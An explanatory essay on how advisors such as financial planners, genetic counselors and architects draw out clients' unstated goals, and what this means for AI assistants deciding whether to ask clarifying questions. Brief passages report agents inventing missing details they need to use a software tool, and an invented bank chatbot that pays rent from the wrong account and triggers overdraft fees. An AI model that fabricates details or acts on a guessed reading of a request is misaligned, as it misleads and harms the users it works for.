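# How professional advisors find out what clients want when clients cannot say, and what AI assistants can take from them

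## Why clients cannot state their goals

Professional advisors often have to find out what a client wants before they can say how to get it. Financial planners, genetic counselors and architects all meet clients who face a large decision, have seldom made one like it, and give a first answer that turns out to be incomplete or wrong. The client may be a person or an organisation, and in genetic counseling is usually a patient. The stated goal is the client's first answer. An unstated goal is something that matters to the decision but that the client has not mentioned. Elicitation means bringing out unstated goals by asking, prompting, showing or observing.

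*In their own words* (Peifer, Zierhut and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 25 genetic counseling clients, held shortly after their sessions. One woman had come worried about her daughter, who is a lot like her. After the counselor told her that many genetic conditions also affect males, she began to think about her son's cancer risk, which she had hardly considered before. The examples for the other two professions are invented. A couple tell a financial planner that they want to retire at 60, but when the planner asks what they will do with the time, one of them turns out to like the job and mostly want to stop commuting. A college asks an architect for a humanities building with forty offices, but the lecturers care more about having somewhere to meet students.

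### The three professions

A financial planner advises people on saving, investing, insurance, tax and retirement, usually by producing a written plan. The relationship can last decades because the plan needs revising whenever the client's income or family changes. The client pays the planner a fee (hourly, flat, or a percentage of the money the planner manages) or pays indirectly through commissions on products the planner sells.

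A genetic counselor explains inherited risk and helps people decide what to do about it, such as whether to take a genetic test. Clients come for different reasons. One counselor quoted in *Cancer Genetic Counselor Information Needs for Risk Communication* sees some people who were just diagnosed with cancer and must choose a treatment, and others who have never had cancer but have a strong family history of it. Contact tends to be short. Pieterse, van Dulmen and colleagues (2005), in *Communication in cancer genetic counselling*, videotaped 130 first visits at a Dutch hospital. The visits lasted 44 minutes on average, and some clients never had a second one. An insurer or a public health service often pays. Counseling is meant to produce an informed decision, which may be to do nothing.

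Before an architect designs a building, someone writes a brief, a document setting out what the building must achieve (Americans call it a program). According to the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an American online reference on building, the standard contracts of the American Institute of Architects make the owner responsible for the brief. But owners' instructions range from vague to very specific, and an owner who lacks the expertise to write the brief hires a consultant, usually someone with architectural training. The owner also pays for the building but may never work in it, so WBDG distinguishes the "client-owner", who makes the major decisions, from the "client-users", who have to live with those decisions.

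### Five reasons a goal goes unstated

The client may not remember the goal when asked, or the goal may be too vague to act on. It may not exist yet, because the client does not know the options. It may conflict with another goal, or with what somebody else wants. The client may also be withholding it. The advisor needs to respond differently in each case.

A forgotten goal is one that the client would recognise at once if someone named it. Asking more questions about the goals the client has already mentioned may never remind them of it.

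A client's goal may be sincere but too vague to act on, such as "financial security" or "a good-quality building". The advisor then has to ask what would count as achieving it. Clients often answer with a comparison. WBDG notes that owners tend to express the quality they want by pointing to other buildings.

Clients who are new to a subject often have no clear goal. Peifer and colleagues found that clients typically arrived without a particular outcome in mind, but could afterwards name things they had gained, such as reassurance, a new view of their family's risk, or a screening test to arrange. Other clients arrive with a goal based on a mistaken idea of what is on offer. Four out of five women in *Tailoring communication in consultations with women from high risk breast cancer families* (2002) expected a genetic test, and Pieterse and colleagues point out that such expectations are high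 even though only some people can have the test. Asking these clients more carefully what they want would not help much, because they need to learn what they could have.

Goals can also conflict, even when the client knows each one well. In a simulated counseling session reported in *Clients' and genetic counselors' perceptions of empathy in Japan*, a participant playing the client said her biggest fear was that her partner might tell her to have an abortion if the fetus had a disease. Asking her what she wanted would not have settled what the two of them should do. A single client's goals can conflict too. An owner who wants more space than the budget allows has to give up some space, some quality, or some of both.

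The evidence on goals that clients hold back is harder to interpret. Pieterse and colleagues had clients fill in a questionnaire before the visit about what mattered to them, then checked videotapes of the visits and found that it barely came up. Clients who had attached more importance to learning how counselors assess susceptibility to cancer asked slightly more medical questions, but the association fell just short of statistical significance. Questions made up only about 2% of what clients said. The researchers suggest that clients may have deferred to the expert or not known what to ask, and that counselors may have answered some questions before clients could ask them, so the findings don't prove that clients were hiding anything. Still, people can evidently be clear enough about a goal to mark it on a form and then not raise it during the visit. When the reason is shame or distrust,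 the remedy probably depends on who is asking.

An advisor who hears nothing about a goal cannot tell from the silence which of these conditions is behind it.

### How much people forget

The most direct measurements of forgetting come from *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), which tested whether people can list their own objectives for a decision they know well. In each of its three studies, participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then went through a prepared master list of common objectives, ticked those that applied, and matched the items they had written to the items they had ticked. A ticked item without a match was an objective the person had left out and recognised only on seeing it.

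| Study | Usable participants | Decision | Objectives ticked (average) | Left out at first (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 MBA students | Choosing a business school, in retrospect | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 70 executive MBA students | Choosing a business school, in retrospect | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 28 MBA students | Choosing a summer internship, still undecided | 14.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues write that participants omitted nearly half of the relevant objectives, but the average in each of the three studies was slightly more than half.

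Participants often left out objectives that they considered important. In the first study, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the top one. The researchers worried that people might rank their own ideas higher out of pride, so in the second study they waited a week before asking for rankings, by which time participants would be less sure which ideas had been theirs. This time, 79% had missed one of their top five and 35% had missed the top one. In the third study, participants rated every objective from 1 to 9. The objectives they had named averaged 7.4 and those they had missed averaged 6.8, compared with 4.7 for an item from the master list that only five people had ticked.

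Lack of effort does not seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the participants who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, and in the first study they did not. The third study is better evidence, since the students were choosing a real internship, had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. They still missed about as much as everyone else. The true omissions may also be larger than the reported ones, because the matching was generous. One student counted a wish for multicultural, multidisciplinary coworkers as a match for the chance to interact with senior managers.

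The same paper describes Keeney's work with Seagate Software, which began in 1995, when its parent company was putting it together from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what the new company should achieve, prompted them with categories such as customers, shareholders and their own careers, and sent each of them a written list to correct. The interviews yielded 39 specific objectives in total. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is a looser test than in the three studies, because the executives did not each mark which of the 39 objectives they personally endorsed. But they were senior people who had plenty of time and a skilled interviewer.

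Bond and colleagues think forgetting is likely to lead to worse decisions, but they offer no direct evidence that it does. Nearly all their participants were business students, and nobody in the three studies had an advisor to talk to. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a motivated client, given time, will produce a full list alone.

### Preferences that form during the asking

A student who ticks "is challenging" may be remembering something that mattered all along, or may be deciding on the spot that it matters. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if it forms when a person is asked about it, rather than being recalled from memory. *The Construction of Preference* (Paul Slovic, 1995) reviews some 25 years of experiments in which people appeared to construct their preferences.

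In the best known of these experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Asked to choose between them, the gamblers split about evenly. Asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher. So the same person could prefer either bet, depending on how the question was asked.

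Slovic explains this by what each question makes people think of first. A price is an amount of money, so people asked for a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. People asked to choose favor the option that is better on the attribute that seems most important, because that choice is easy to justify. The same pattern appeared when people compared two road safety programs. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same figures with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

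Economists had reason to dislike this result, because their theories assume that people's order of preference does not depend on how they are asked. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it. They controlled for a long list of possible flaws and still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a client has when choosing a house design or a genetic test.

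Wording alone can have a similar effect. People are far more likely to accept a medical procedure when told that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead, according to the preface to *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a book of research edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic. In the publisher's description of the book, Lichtenstein and Slovic present people as building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

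The way an advisor asks about a client's goals can change the answer. A planner who has a client rank three retirement goals may get a different order from a planner who asks how much the client would pay for each, even if both record the answers correctly. Slovic and two colleagues compared the designers of surveys that put a money value on the environment to architects, who build an expression of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on informed consent in medicine. If a doctor's way of presenting the options helps create the patient's preference, letting the patient decide does not remove the doctor's influence. MacLean advised using that influence consciously and without dominating, though he gave no simple rules for doing so.

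Clients can still have real goals. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. That covers much of what the three professions deal with, but someone who has hated commuting for twenty years does not make up the feeling when a planner asks. Some constructed preferences are also short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the shifts in preference people made while reaching a decision had faded a week later, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. This is weak evidence for the memory reading of the master-list studies, because the internship students rated the missed objectives highly about five days after ticking them, but the two sets of experiments measured different things. The ticks probably reflect both remembered and constructed goals.

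### Requests to an AI assistant

When a user types a sentence or two, an AI assistant usually starts work. The typed request serves as the stated goal, and it can fall short for the same five reasons as a client's. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Some had an unclear aim, such as "help me work on this text", which could mean translating or summarising, while others had a clear aim but lacked details, such as a request to recommend a laptop that gave no budget. The models tested, all since superseded, asked a clarifying question in fewer than 11% of such cases. The omissions matter most when the assistant is carrying out a task by itself. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, leaving the goal ambiguous or unstated lowered the completion rate by 57.2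 percentage points, although in some of those runs the agent had stopped to ask for what was missing.

Users often supply the missing part later. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. They compared the first and last versions of questions that the junior researchers had rewritten after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information absent from the first. The added information was most often the scope of the question (45% of the 176), followed by the correct technical term (37%) and what the user wanted from the answer (33%). Because the sample includes only rewritten questions, it shows what people tend to leave out but not how common incomplete requests are. A missing technical term is hard to supply on request because the user may not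 know it exists.

Some users cannot state their goals because they have not yet worked out what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the result, and requests "a unique tone", but cannot say what kind when the assistant asks. The user realises they want a story that is restrained but still revealing only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. To train models for this situation, Kim and colleagues assume that the user already leans towards some preference and needs help to discover it. They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction, and that an assistant would then have more influence over what they come to want.

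## Deciding whether to ask, infer or go ahead

Once a client has stated a goal, the advisor can ask for any missing details, infer them from other information, or go ahead on the most likely reading. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) illustrates the choice with an invented bank chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which uses up the balance and triggers overdraft fees. Asking first would have prevented this, and checking earlier payments might have, if the customer had always used the card.

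### Advisors who must ask

The law often requires financial advisors to ask. In the European Union, the investment directive MiFID II requires a firm that gives investment advice to find out the client's knowledge and experience of investing, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including tolerance for risk). Under a 2017 regulation supplementing the directive, a firm without this information "shall not recommend investment services or financial instruments to the client". The firm must also take reasonable steps to make sure the answers are reliable, for instance by using questions that clients are likely to understand. These duties remain entirely with the firm even if software gives the advice.

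The duty applies to firms that give advice, and mostly not to firms that only carry out orders. When a client decides alone to buy a simple product such as listed shares, the firm can usually place the order without asking any of this, as long as it warns the client that it has not assessed the purchase. An AI assistant receives both requests for advice and orders in the same text box, and for most of them no law requires it to ask anything first.

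A financial advisor on commission gains from a sale, while the client bears the loss if the product is unsuitable. An advisor who considered only their own interests would therefore ask too little, which is a good reason not to let advisors decide whether to ask. But the law covers only a fixed set of topics, so the couple who wanted to retire at 60 could answer every question about risk and losses without mentioning that they really wanted to stop commuting.

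### When a question is worth its cost

An advisor who is free to choose can use a simple rule from decision theory: ask if the expected loss that the question avoids is greater than the cost of asking. Let *p* be the probability that the default reading is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of the question. The rule is then to ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the default reading is right 70% of the time, an error wastes 20 minutes of the client's time, and a question takes 1 minute. Going ahead without asking wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so a 1-minute question is worth asking. If the default reading is right 97% of the time, the question saves only 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 minutes and is not worth asking. The break-even point is 95%. If an error wasted 200 minutes, the break-even point would rise to 99.5%, so before a client signs for a house, an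 advisor might reasonably double-check something that is almost certainly right.

Uncertainty justifies a question only when the answer could change the recommendation. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) builds this into a test in which an assistant has to work out which of several objects, such as jackets, a user is referring to. At each turn the assistant either names an object or asks about one attribute, for a fixed penalty of 0.1.

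The rule works only if the client can answer and the answer settles the doubt. Both conditions hold for a user who wants a laptop and forgot to mention the budget, but they fail for many of the unstated goals described earlier. A client who has forgotten a goal may not recall it when asked an open question, and a user who wants "a unique tone" may be unable to say which tone. If a question settles the doubt only one time in ten, it saves 0.6 minutes on average even when *p* is 70%, and the advisor should try something else. The advisor also has to estimate *p*, and will set it too high after overlooking a second reading of the request.

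Inferring and going ahead can both be better than the simple rule suggests. Looking through a client's records raises *p* without using the client's time. Stating an assumption lowers *L*. If a user can then spot and correct a wrong assumption in 2 minutes instead of 20, going ahead with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.6 minutes on average, which is less time than the question takes. This works for a draft email, which the user can throw away, but not for a rent payment or a finished building.

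### Whether models ask without being told to

Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems in five simulated settings, including stacking blocks and directing rovers. In each problem, a person wanted a robot to achieve between two and six goals, but the robot's list of goals was missing at least one. The researchers gave language models the robot's list, the person's mistaken understanding of the starting situation, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. They then asked the models to name all of the person's goals.

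None of the four models asked a question, but two things weaken this evidence. The prompts asked what the person's goals could be and specified the format of the final answer, so replying with a question would have gone against the instructions. The models were also fairly small, with openly available weights. Still, their guesses were often wrong. For Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the two models that finished most of the problems, between 1% and 52% of answers were completely correct, depending on the model and setting.

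Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that something is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, though, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones.

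That gap probably overstates how well the models could recognise ambiguity. Most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that gave every question that label would catch all the ambiguous ones. The researchers attribute the gap to training that rewards answers human raters find helpful, which teaches models not to express doubt. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often. If the same holds for a user's own files, an assistant with a lot of background material might be less likely to ask about something the material leaves out.

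The models in this study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, but other studies show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues' models also rarely asked about the gaps in real requests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two more benchmarks. In one, ten models asked too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In the other, agents tended to make up missing details that they needed to use a software tool.

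### How well models ask when told to

An assistant that does ask may still ask the wrong questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this that uses three language models. The first plays a user who has hidden preferences and answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The second is the assistant being tested, which asks one question per turn and then attempts the task. The third judges whether the attempt satisfies every hidden preference. The conversation ends when an attempt does, or when the assistant runs out of turns.

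The benchmark has three tasks. The first is the game of Twenty Questions, in which the assistant has to identify an object. In the second it answers a request for advice from a user with one to three hidden preferences, and in the third it summarises a text to suit the user. The advice task comes closest to professional work. Its results varied more by topic than by model:

| Topic of the request | Success with one hidden preference | Success with three hidden preferences |
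|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Travel and restaurants | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

Each range runs from the worst to the best of four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Tsaknakis and colleagues summarise success across the whole benchmark as 32% to 98%, but the lowest individual result was 7%, in Twenty Questions when the assistant did not know the category.

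One example shows how an assistant can waste its questions. A user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, so it learned what it needed in three questions. Qwen also began with cuisine, but then followed up on the reply by asking which region of India, which dishes from that region and which festivals. It didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Each question followed sensibly from the previous answer, but the series drifted away from what mattered. A human advisor who pursues the first interesting thing a client mentions could make the same mistake.

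The models are small and old, and each figure comes from three runs with only ten simulated users. The scoring is also noisy. When the researchers had stronger models check the judge's work, they found that the judge had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. The results for medical care and finance are encouraging, but each simulated user has a short list of fixed preferences and can always state them, while real clients may have forgotten theirs or not formed them yet.

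The benchmark also gives assistants no reason to stop asking, apart from the turn limit. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does, with scoring close to the expected-value rule. An assistant earns one point for working out what the user meant, and loses points for the length of its output and for questions that don't help. The researchers compare the assistant's score with a reference strategy's score and with the best score possible by answering immediately. The difference between the last two scores is how much good questions could gain.

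Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 56% of that gain. It asked an average of 1.4 questions per conversation and understood the user 84% of the time. K2 Think V2 asked an average of 4.1 questions and understood the user 74% of the time. Because it took many turns and its output was expensive, it did far worse than if it had answered at once. So some models would improve by asking fewer questions.

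The value of asking also depended on the user. Qwen 3.5 Flash missed 75% of the available gain with a cooperative simulated user, 96% with a vague one, and practically all of it with one who gave contradictory answers. In a separate test on product recommendations, the best of three models did barely better than recommending something immediately. Ta and colleagues kept only requests that were visibly ambiguous and whose answers would change with clarification, so asking probably helps less with ordinary requests. On the other hand, they chose how heavily to penalize each question, and they note that extra confirmation may be worth more when the stakes are high.

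In the second half of the hidden-goals experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told three of their models to ask questions. Another language model, which knew the true goals, replied as the person, but its replies were not always reliable. Gemma's share of completely correct block-stacking answers rose from 13% to 42% with one wording of the prompt and from 11% to 47% with another. Qwen's share of completely correct answers on the rover problems fell from 52% to 37% with the first wording. Both models also added goals that the person did not have more often after reading the replies. Some replies contained false statements, such as that the list of goals in the problem file was complete. Others simply listed the goals, which left the model little to work out. The researchers conclude that asking helps a lot under certain conditions, but not always.

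### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, lists one of its rules as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, the type that users and developers can override most easily. It tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, which is the expected-value rule without the numbers. The assistant should go ahead and state its assumptions when the request is reasonably clear, and ask when the request is too ambiguous or a mistake would be too serious.

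The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) bars the assistant from asking what a user intends in order to decide whether to refuse. Someone with bad intentions can lie, so the answer would probably not help much, and asking would treat everyone else with suspicion.

OpenAI updated the Spec again in August 2026. The summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* includes false premises and clarity about what a model can do, but not clarifying questions. In September 2025, the company had added a principle borrowed directly from the professions for agents that take actions. The assistant should act like a consultant with an agreed scope of work, limiting its actions, subgoals and costs to those the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. It should also prefer reversible actions. A request to pay the rent arguably implies permission to use the checking account, so keeping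 to the agreed scope might not have saved the bank's customer from overdraft fees. Preferring reversible actions might have, by leading the chatbot to schedule the payment.

Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models, puts more weight on inference. The January 2026 version asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the unstated goals and standards behind a request. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out alone, so the constitution asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are easy to see and undo. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

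Both companies therefore leave the decision to the model's judgment, whereas European law takes it away from the investment advisor. It is hard to tell from what the companies publish how well the models judge. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of OpenAI's test prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. But the 596 prompts cover the whole Spec and exclude tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the results include no separate score for clarifying questions.

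### The costs of asking and of guessing

Users dislike waiting. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time because it had found that users preferred faster responses, and in March it promoted GPT-5.4 partly as needing less back and forth. Neither example is specifically about clarifying questions, but a question delays the result by at least as long as the user takes to reply. That could be hours if the user has left an agent to work alone. The worked example assumes that asking takes one minute, which is realistic only when the client is already in the conversation.

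The irritation that questions cause is harder to measure. A client may willingly answer one good question but resent the fourth, especially if the answers were in a document they already sent. Genetic counselors reduce this risk by explaining why they are asking, and an assistant can do the same in a few words. Clarifying questions may have another drawback if they affect how carefully users check the assistant's answer.

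The strongest reason not to ask is that the advisor may not use the answer. When Tsaknakis and colleagues sorted the mistakes their models made in giving advice, the most common were contradicting a preference the assistant had already discovered and applying it only partly in the final answer. In such cases the client has spent time answering for little benefit, and may still assume that the advice reflects what they said.

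A wrong guess is easier to miss than an annoying question, because a client who sees the finished work may not realise that the advisor chose between two readings of the request. The error then wastes more than the 20 minutes in the example, since nobody corrects it until the client has acted on it. A plausible guess can also influence a client whose preference is still forming. A client with no view on whether a letter should be formal may accept a formal draft, and the advisor will never learn whether they would have preferred an informal one.

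There is some direct evidence that people prefer the answers an assistant gives after asking questions. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, built a coding assistant that first judges whether a request is clear. If it isn't, the assistant asks questions and judges again before writing any code. Student raters preferred its final answers to those of an ordinary assistant in about 80% of cases. But the underlying model was tiny, and without the questions it could misread even a simple request. Given an unfinished function with a note to fetch a user's data, it explained what the function was for instead of completing it. A stronger model would get more requests like that right the first time, so asking would improve its answers less.

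## Agreeing what the conversation is for

A clarifying question fills a gap in a request, but it doesn't establish whether the request is about the right thing. Genetic counselors check this first, by spending the opening minutes of a session agreeing with the client what the session is for. They call this contracting. The Jackson Laboratory, an American genetics research institute, describes contracting as a conversation about what the provider plans to discuss and what the client expects.

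In an invented example, a counselor tells a new client, "Your doctor sent you because your mother and your aunt both had breast cancer before 50. We have about 40 minutes. I usually go through the family history and then explain what a test could show. What are you hoping to get out of today?" The client wants to know whether she should have the test. The counselor asks, "What else would you like to talk about?" The client asks how long the results take. "We'll cover that," the counselor says. "What else?" After a pause, the client says, "My sister and I haven't spoken for four years. If I have the gene, do I have to tell her?"

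"The test might tell you something about your sister as well," the counselor says, "and you'd have to decide what to do about it." She suggests starting with what the test can show and spending the rest of the time on the sister. The client would rather start with the sister, because she may not want the test if it means getting in touch with her, and the counselor agrees. Twenty minutes later, while they are drawing the family tree, the client mentions that she is trying to get pregnant. The counselor asks whether she wants to make time for that today, and they decide to leave the timing of results to a follow-up letter.

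### The steps and the reasons for them

The genetic counselor starts with the reason for the referral because the client may not know it. Farmer (2023) interviewed ten adults shortly after their counseling sessions and found that many had come without a clear idea of why they were there.

The advisor then asks an open question about what the client hopes to get from the conversation. Counselors interviewed for *Cancer Genetic Counselor Information Needs for Risk Communication* commonly begin with "What brought you here today?" or "What do you want to get out of this session?"

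One open question rarely brings out everything a client wants to discuss. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but "What can I do for you today?" often draws out only one. A client who has given one answer may assume that the advisor now wants to deal with it. Asking "what else?" shows the client that they can raise more, and asking again gives them time to decide whether to mention something awkward.

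The wording and timing of the follow-up matter. The same review classes "Is there anything else you'd like to discuss?" as negatively tilted, meaning it favours the answer no, whereas "what else?" implies that there is more. *Agenda-Setting Revisited* (2015) examined 407 visits to 85 American doctors, who asked for further concerns in only 32% of them. Questions such as "Any other concerns?" were more likely to raise a new topic than "Do you have any questions?", and they worked better early in the visit than late.

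The counselor then restates or explores the answers, which lets the client hear what the counselor has understood. Next, they agree an agenda. Counselors try not to steer the client's decision (the principle of nondirectiveness), but they have their own topics to cover, such as what a test can and cannot show. Both sets of topics have to fit into a short visit. Sessions averaged 38 minutes for the 416 clients surveyed in *Insights Into Working Alliance* (MacFarlane, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

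The agenda stays open to change. *The impact of language discordance on genetic counselors' ability*, a study of sessions across a language barrier, lists five parts of contracting, the last of which is modifying the agenda throughout the session. The counselor may be the one to reopen it. One client told Peifer and colleagues about coming in for a specific issue and needing someone to notice the other issues.

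### What counselors do in practice

American training programs for genetic counselors work from the Accreditation Council for Genetic Counselors' *Practice-Based Competencies for Genetic Counselors* (2023), which lists the skills a newly qualified counselor needs. It describes contracting, but until recently nobody had systematically checked whether counselors did it as described.

Baldry, Baty and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the practice‐based competencies to evaluate and characterize the contracting process*, looked for contracting in transcripts of 148 simulated prenatal and cancer sessions. They rated four skills from the competencies as absent, minimal, adequate or excellent: describing the counseling process, eliciting the client's concerns, building those concerns into an agenda, and changing the agenda when new concerns came up. After trying out the scale on 60 transcripts, three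 of the researchers rated the other 88 independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

Counselors used each of the four skills in 88% to 98% of sessions, and the average rating for each was "adequate". Counselors also did three things that were not among the competencies. Some checked whether they had dealt with the client's concerns, some invited the client to interrupt, and some gave the client's partner a chance to raise concerns.

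Clients can reopen the agenda more easily when the advisor has invited them to interrupt, because they do not have to wait for a pause. Drawing a client's partner into the conversation can also help. One client whom Peifer and colleagues interviewed was grateful that the counselor had encouraged her quiet husband to talk, because it kept her from feeling singled out. But a partner's presence may also keep a client silent. In the Japanese simulation described earlier, the client most feared what her partner might tell her to do.

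These results show that counselors know how to contract, at least with a simulated client, but not that contracting brought out what the client cared about. A counselor who asked for concerns once and moved on would presumably still have been credited with the skill.

Doctors seem to set agendas much less often than counselors do. *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits* (Hood-Medland, White and colleagues, 2021) examined videos of 83 visits by patients taking opioids for chronic pain. The doctors, who were still in training, set an agenda in only 11% of the visits. The study's definition was strict: the doctor had to seek or confirm a list of topics before discussing the first one, and an open question alone did not count. Earlier studies with other definitions had found agenda setting in 32% to 68% of visits, so some of the gap between doctors and counselors comes from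 how researchers define it.

Hood-Medland and colleagues also counted surprise topics, which patients brought up later in the visit. Visits averaged 2.7 of these when the doctor had set an agenda and 4.3 when the doctor had not. This is consistent with an agenda bringing concerns out early, but only nine visits had an agenda, and the doctors who set one may have been better organised in other ways. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter*, the plan for a systematic review, links agenda setting to other benefits, including more satisfied patients and fewer unaddressed concerns. It also warns that researchers have defined and measured the practice inconsistently.

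### The GC-PRO trial

A trial could show whether a better opening causes better sessions. *Maintaining Quality of Genetic Counseling Services While Maximizing Efficiency* (Cragun, Fisher and colleagues, October 2026) describes one called GC-PRO. The paper is a protocol, a plan published before there are findings, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

The trial will train counselors in three skills, including tailoring and streamlining. Tailoring means adapting a session to what matters most to the client. Cragun and colleagues divide it into assessing, acknowledging and applying, and set a minimum count for each. Streamlining covers the questions counselors ask about medical and family history, and requires counselors to explain why they are asking.

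| Step | What the counselor does | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Gives the reason for the visit, then asks direct open questions or "what else" about the client's needs, values or goals | Two questions, near the beginning |
| Acknowledge | Reflects, explores or clarifies the client's answers | Twice, soon after the answers |
| Apply | Connects explanations or recommendations to what the client said | Twice during the session |
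| Explain why | Says how the answers to a group of questions will help | Once |

Streamlining also requires counselors to drop any question that is not critical to assessing risk or planning care. In the first stage of the GC-PRO research, history-taking was one of the main things that lengthened sessions, and it was associated with lower client ratings. Long series of questions frustrated some clients when the counselor never used the answers. Community advisers to the project added that unexplained questions can damage trust, especially when the information is sensitive or the client has already spent time on a questionnaire.

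When a client wanders off the subject, counselors may redirect them with "yes, and", acknowledging the remark and moving straight on to the next topic. This could work against tailoring. The invented client's remark about getting pregnant digressed from the family tree, and a counselor in a hurry might have steered her back to questions about her aunts. Cragun and colleagues leave redirection to the counselor's discretion.

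For the third skill, the counselor picks three to five main messages. For each one, the counselor asks what the client already knows or thinks, explains the point in two or three sentences, and asks for a reaction. The method comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling in which the counselor first asks permission to discuss the topic. Cragun and colleagues dropped this step because counselors usually have to cover certain topics anyway, and asking clients what they want and then ignoring the answer would be insensitive.

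The researchers plan to recruit about 20 counselors and 994 clients at two American university health systems. They will divide the counselors into six groups by hospital and specialty. All the groups will start with their usual practice, then switch to the new method in random order over 15 months, each after about eight hours of training. Clients will not know which method their counselor is using, and neither will the coders who score a sample of recordings for how fully the counselors used the skills.

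The main outcome is visit length, and the trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-minute difference. Clients will also rate the session on measures such as trust, empowerment and working alliance. The researchers want to save time without lowering these ratings unacceptably. One threshold is an average of 9 out of 10 for overall quality. Clients in the first stage already gave 9.4, according to MacFarlane and colleagues, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

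Even a good result would be weak evidence for "what else" in particular, because counselors will learn all three skills together. None of the planned outcomes measures how many goals clients bring up. But Cragun and colleagues cite a 2023 study of ordinary clinic visits in which direct open questions followed by "what else" were more effective at drawing out what patients wanted to discuss.

### How the opening fails

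An advisor can announce an agenda without agreeing it with the client. In one of the visits that Hood-Medland and colleagues transcribed, the patient began with a fever, a cough and a sore throat. When the doctor tried to confirm these as the topics for the day, the patient explained that she had called because she hadn't had her Coumadin, a blood thinner, checked, and added that her legs felt restless. The doctor tried again, listing the fever and cough as one topic and the legs as another, but the patient went on describing her legs. Finally the doctor told her they would start with the fever and cough.

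The researchers regard this as a success because the doctor kept the visit from becoming more disorganised. But the doctor's list left out the blood thinner, which was the patient's reason for calling. The doctor might have caught the omission by asking, "What have I missed?"

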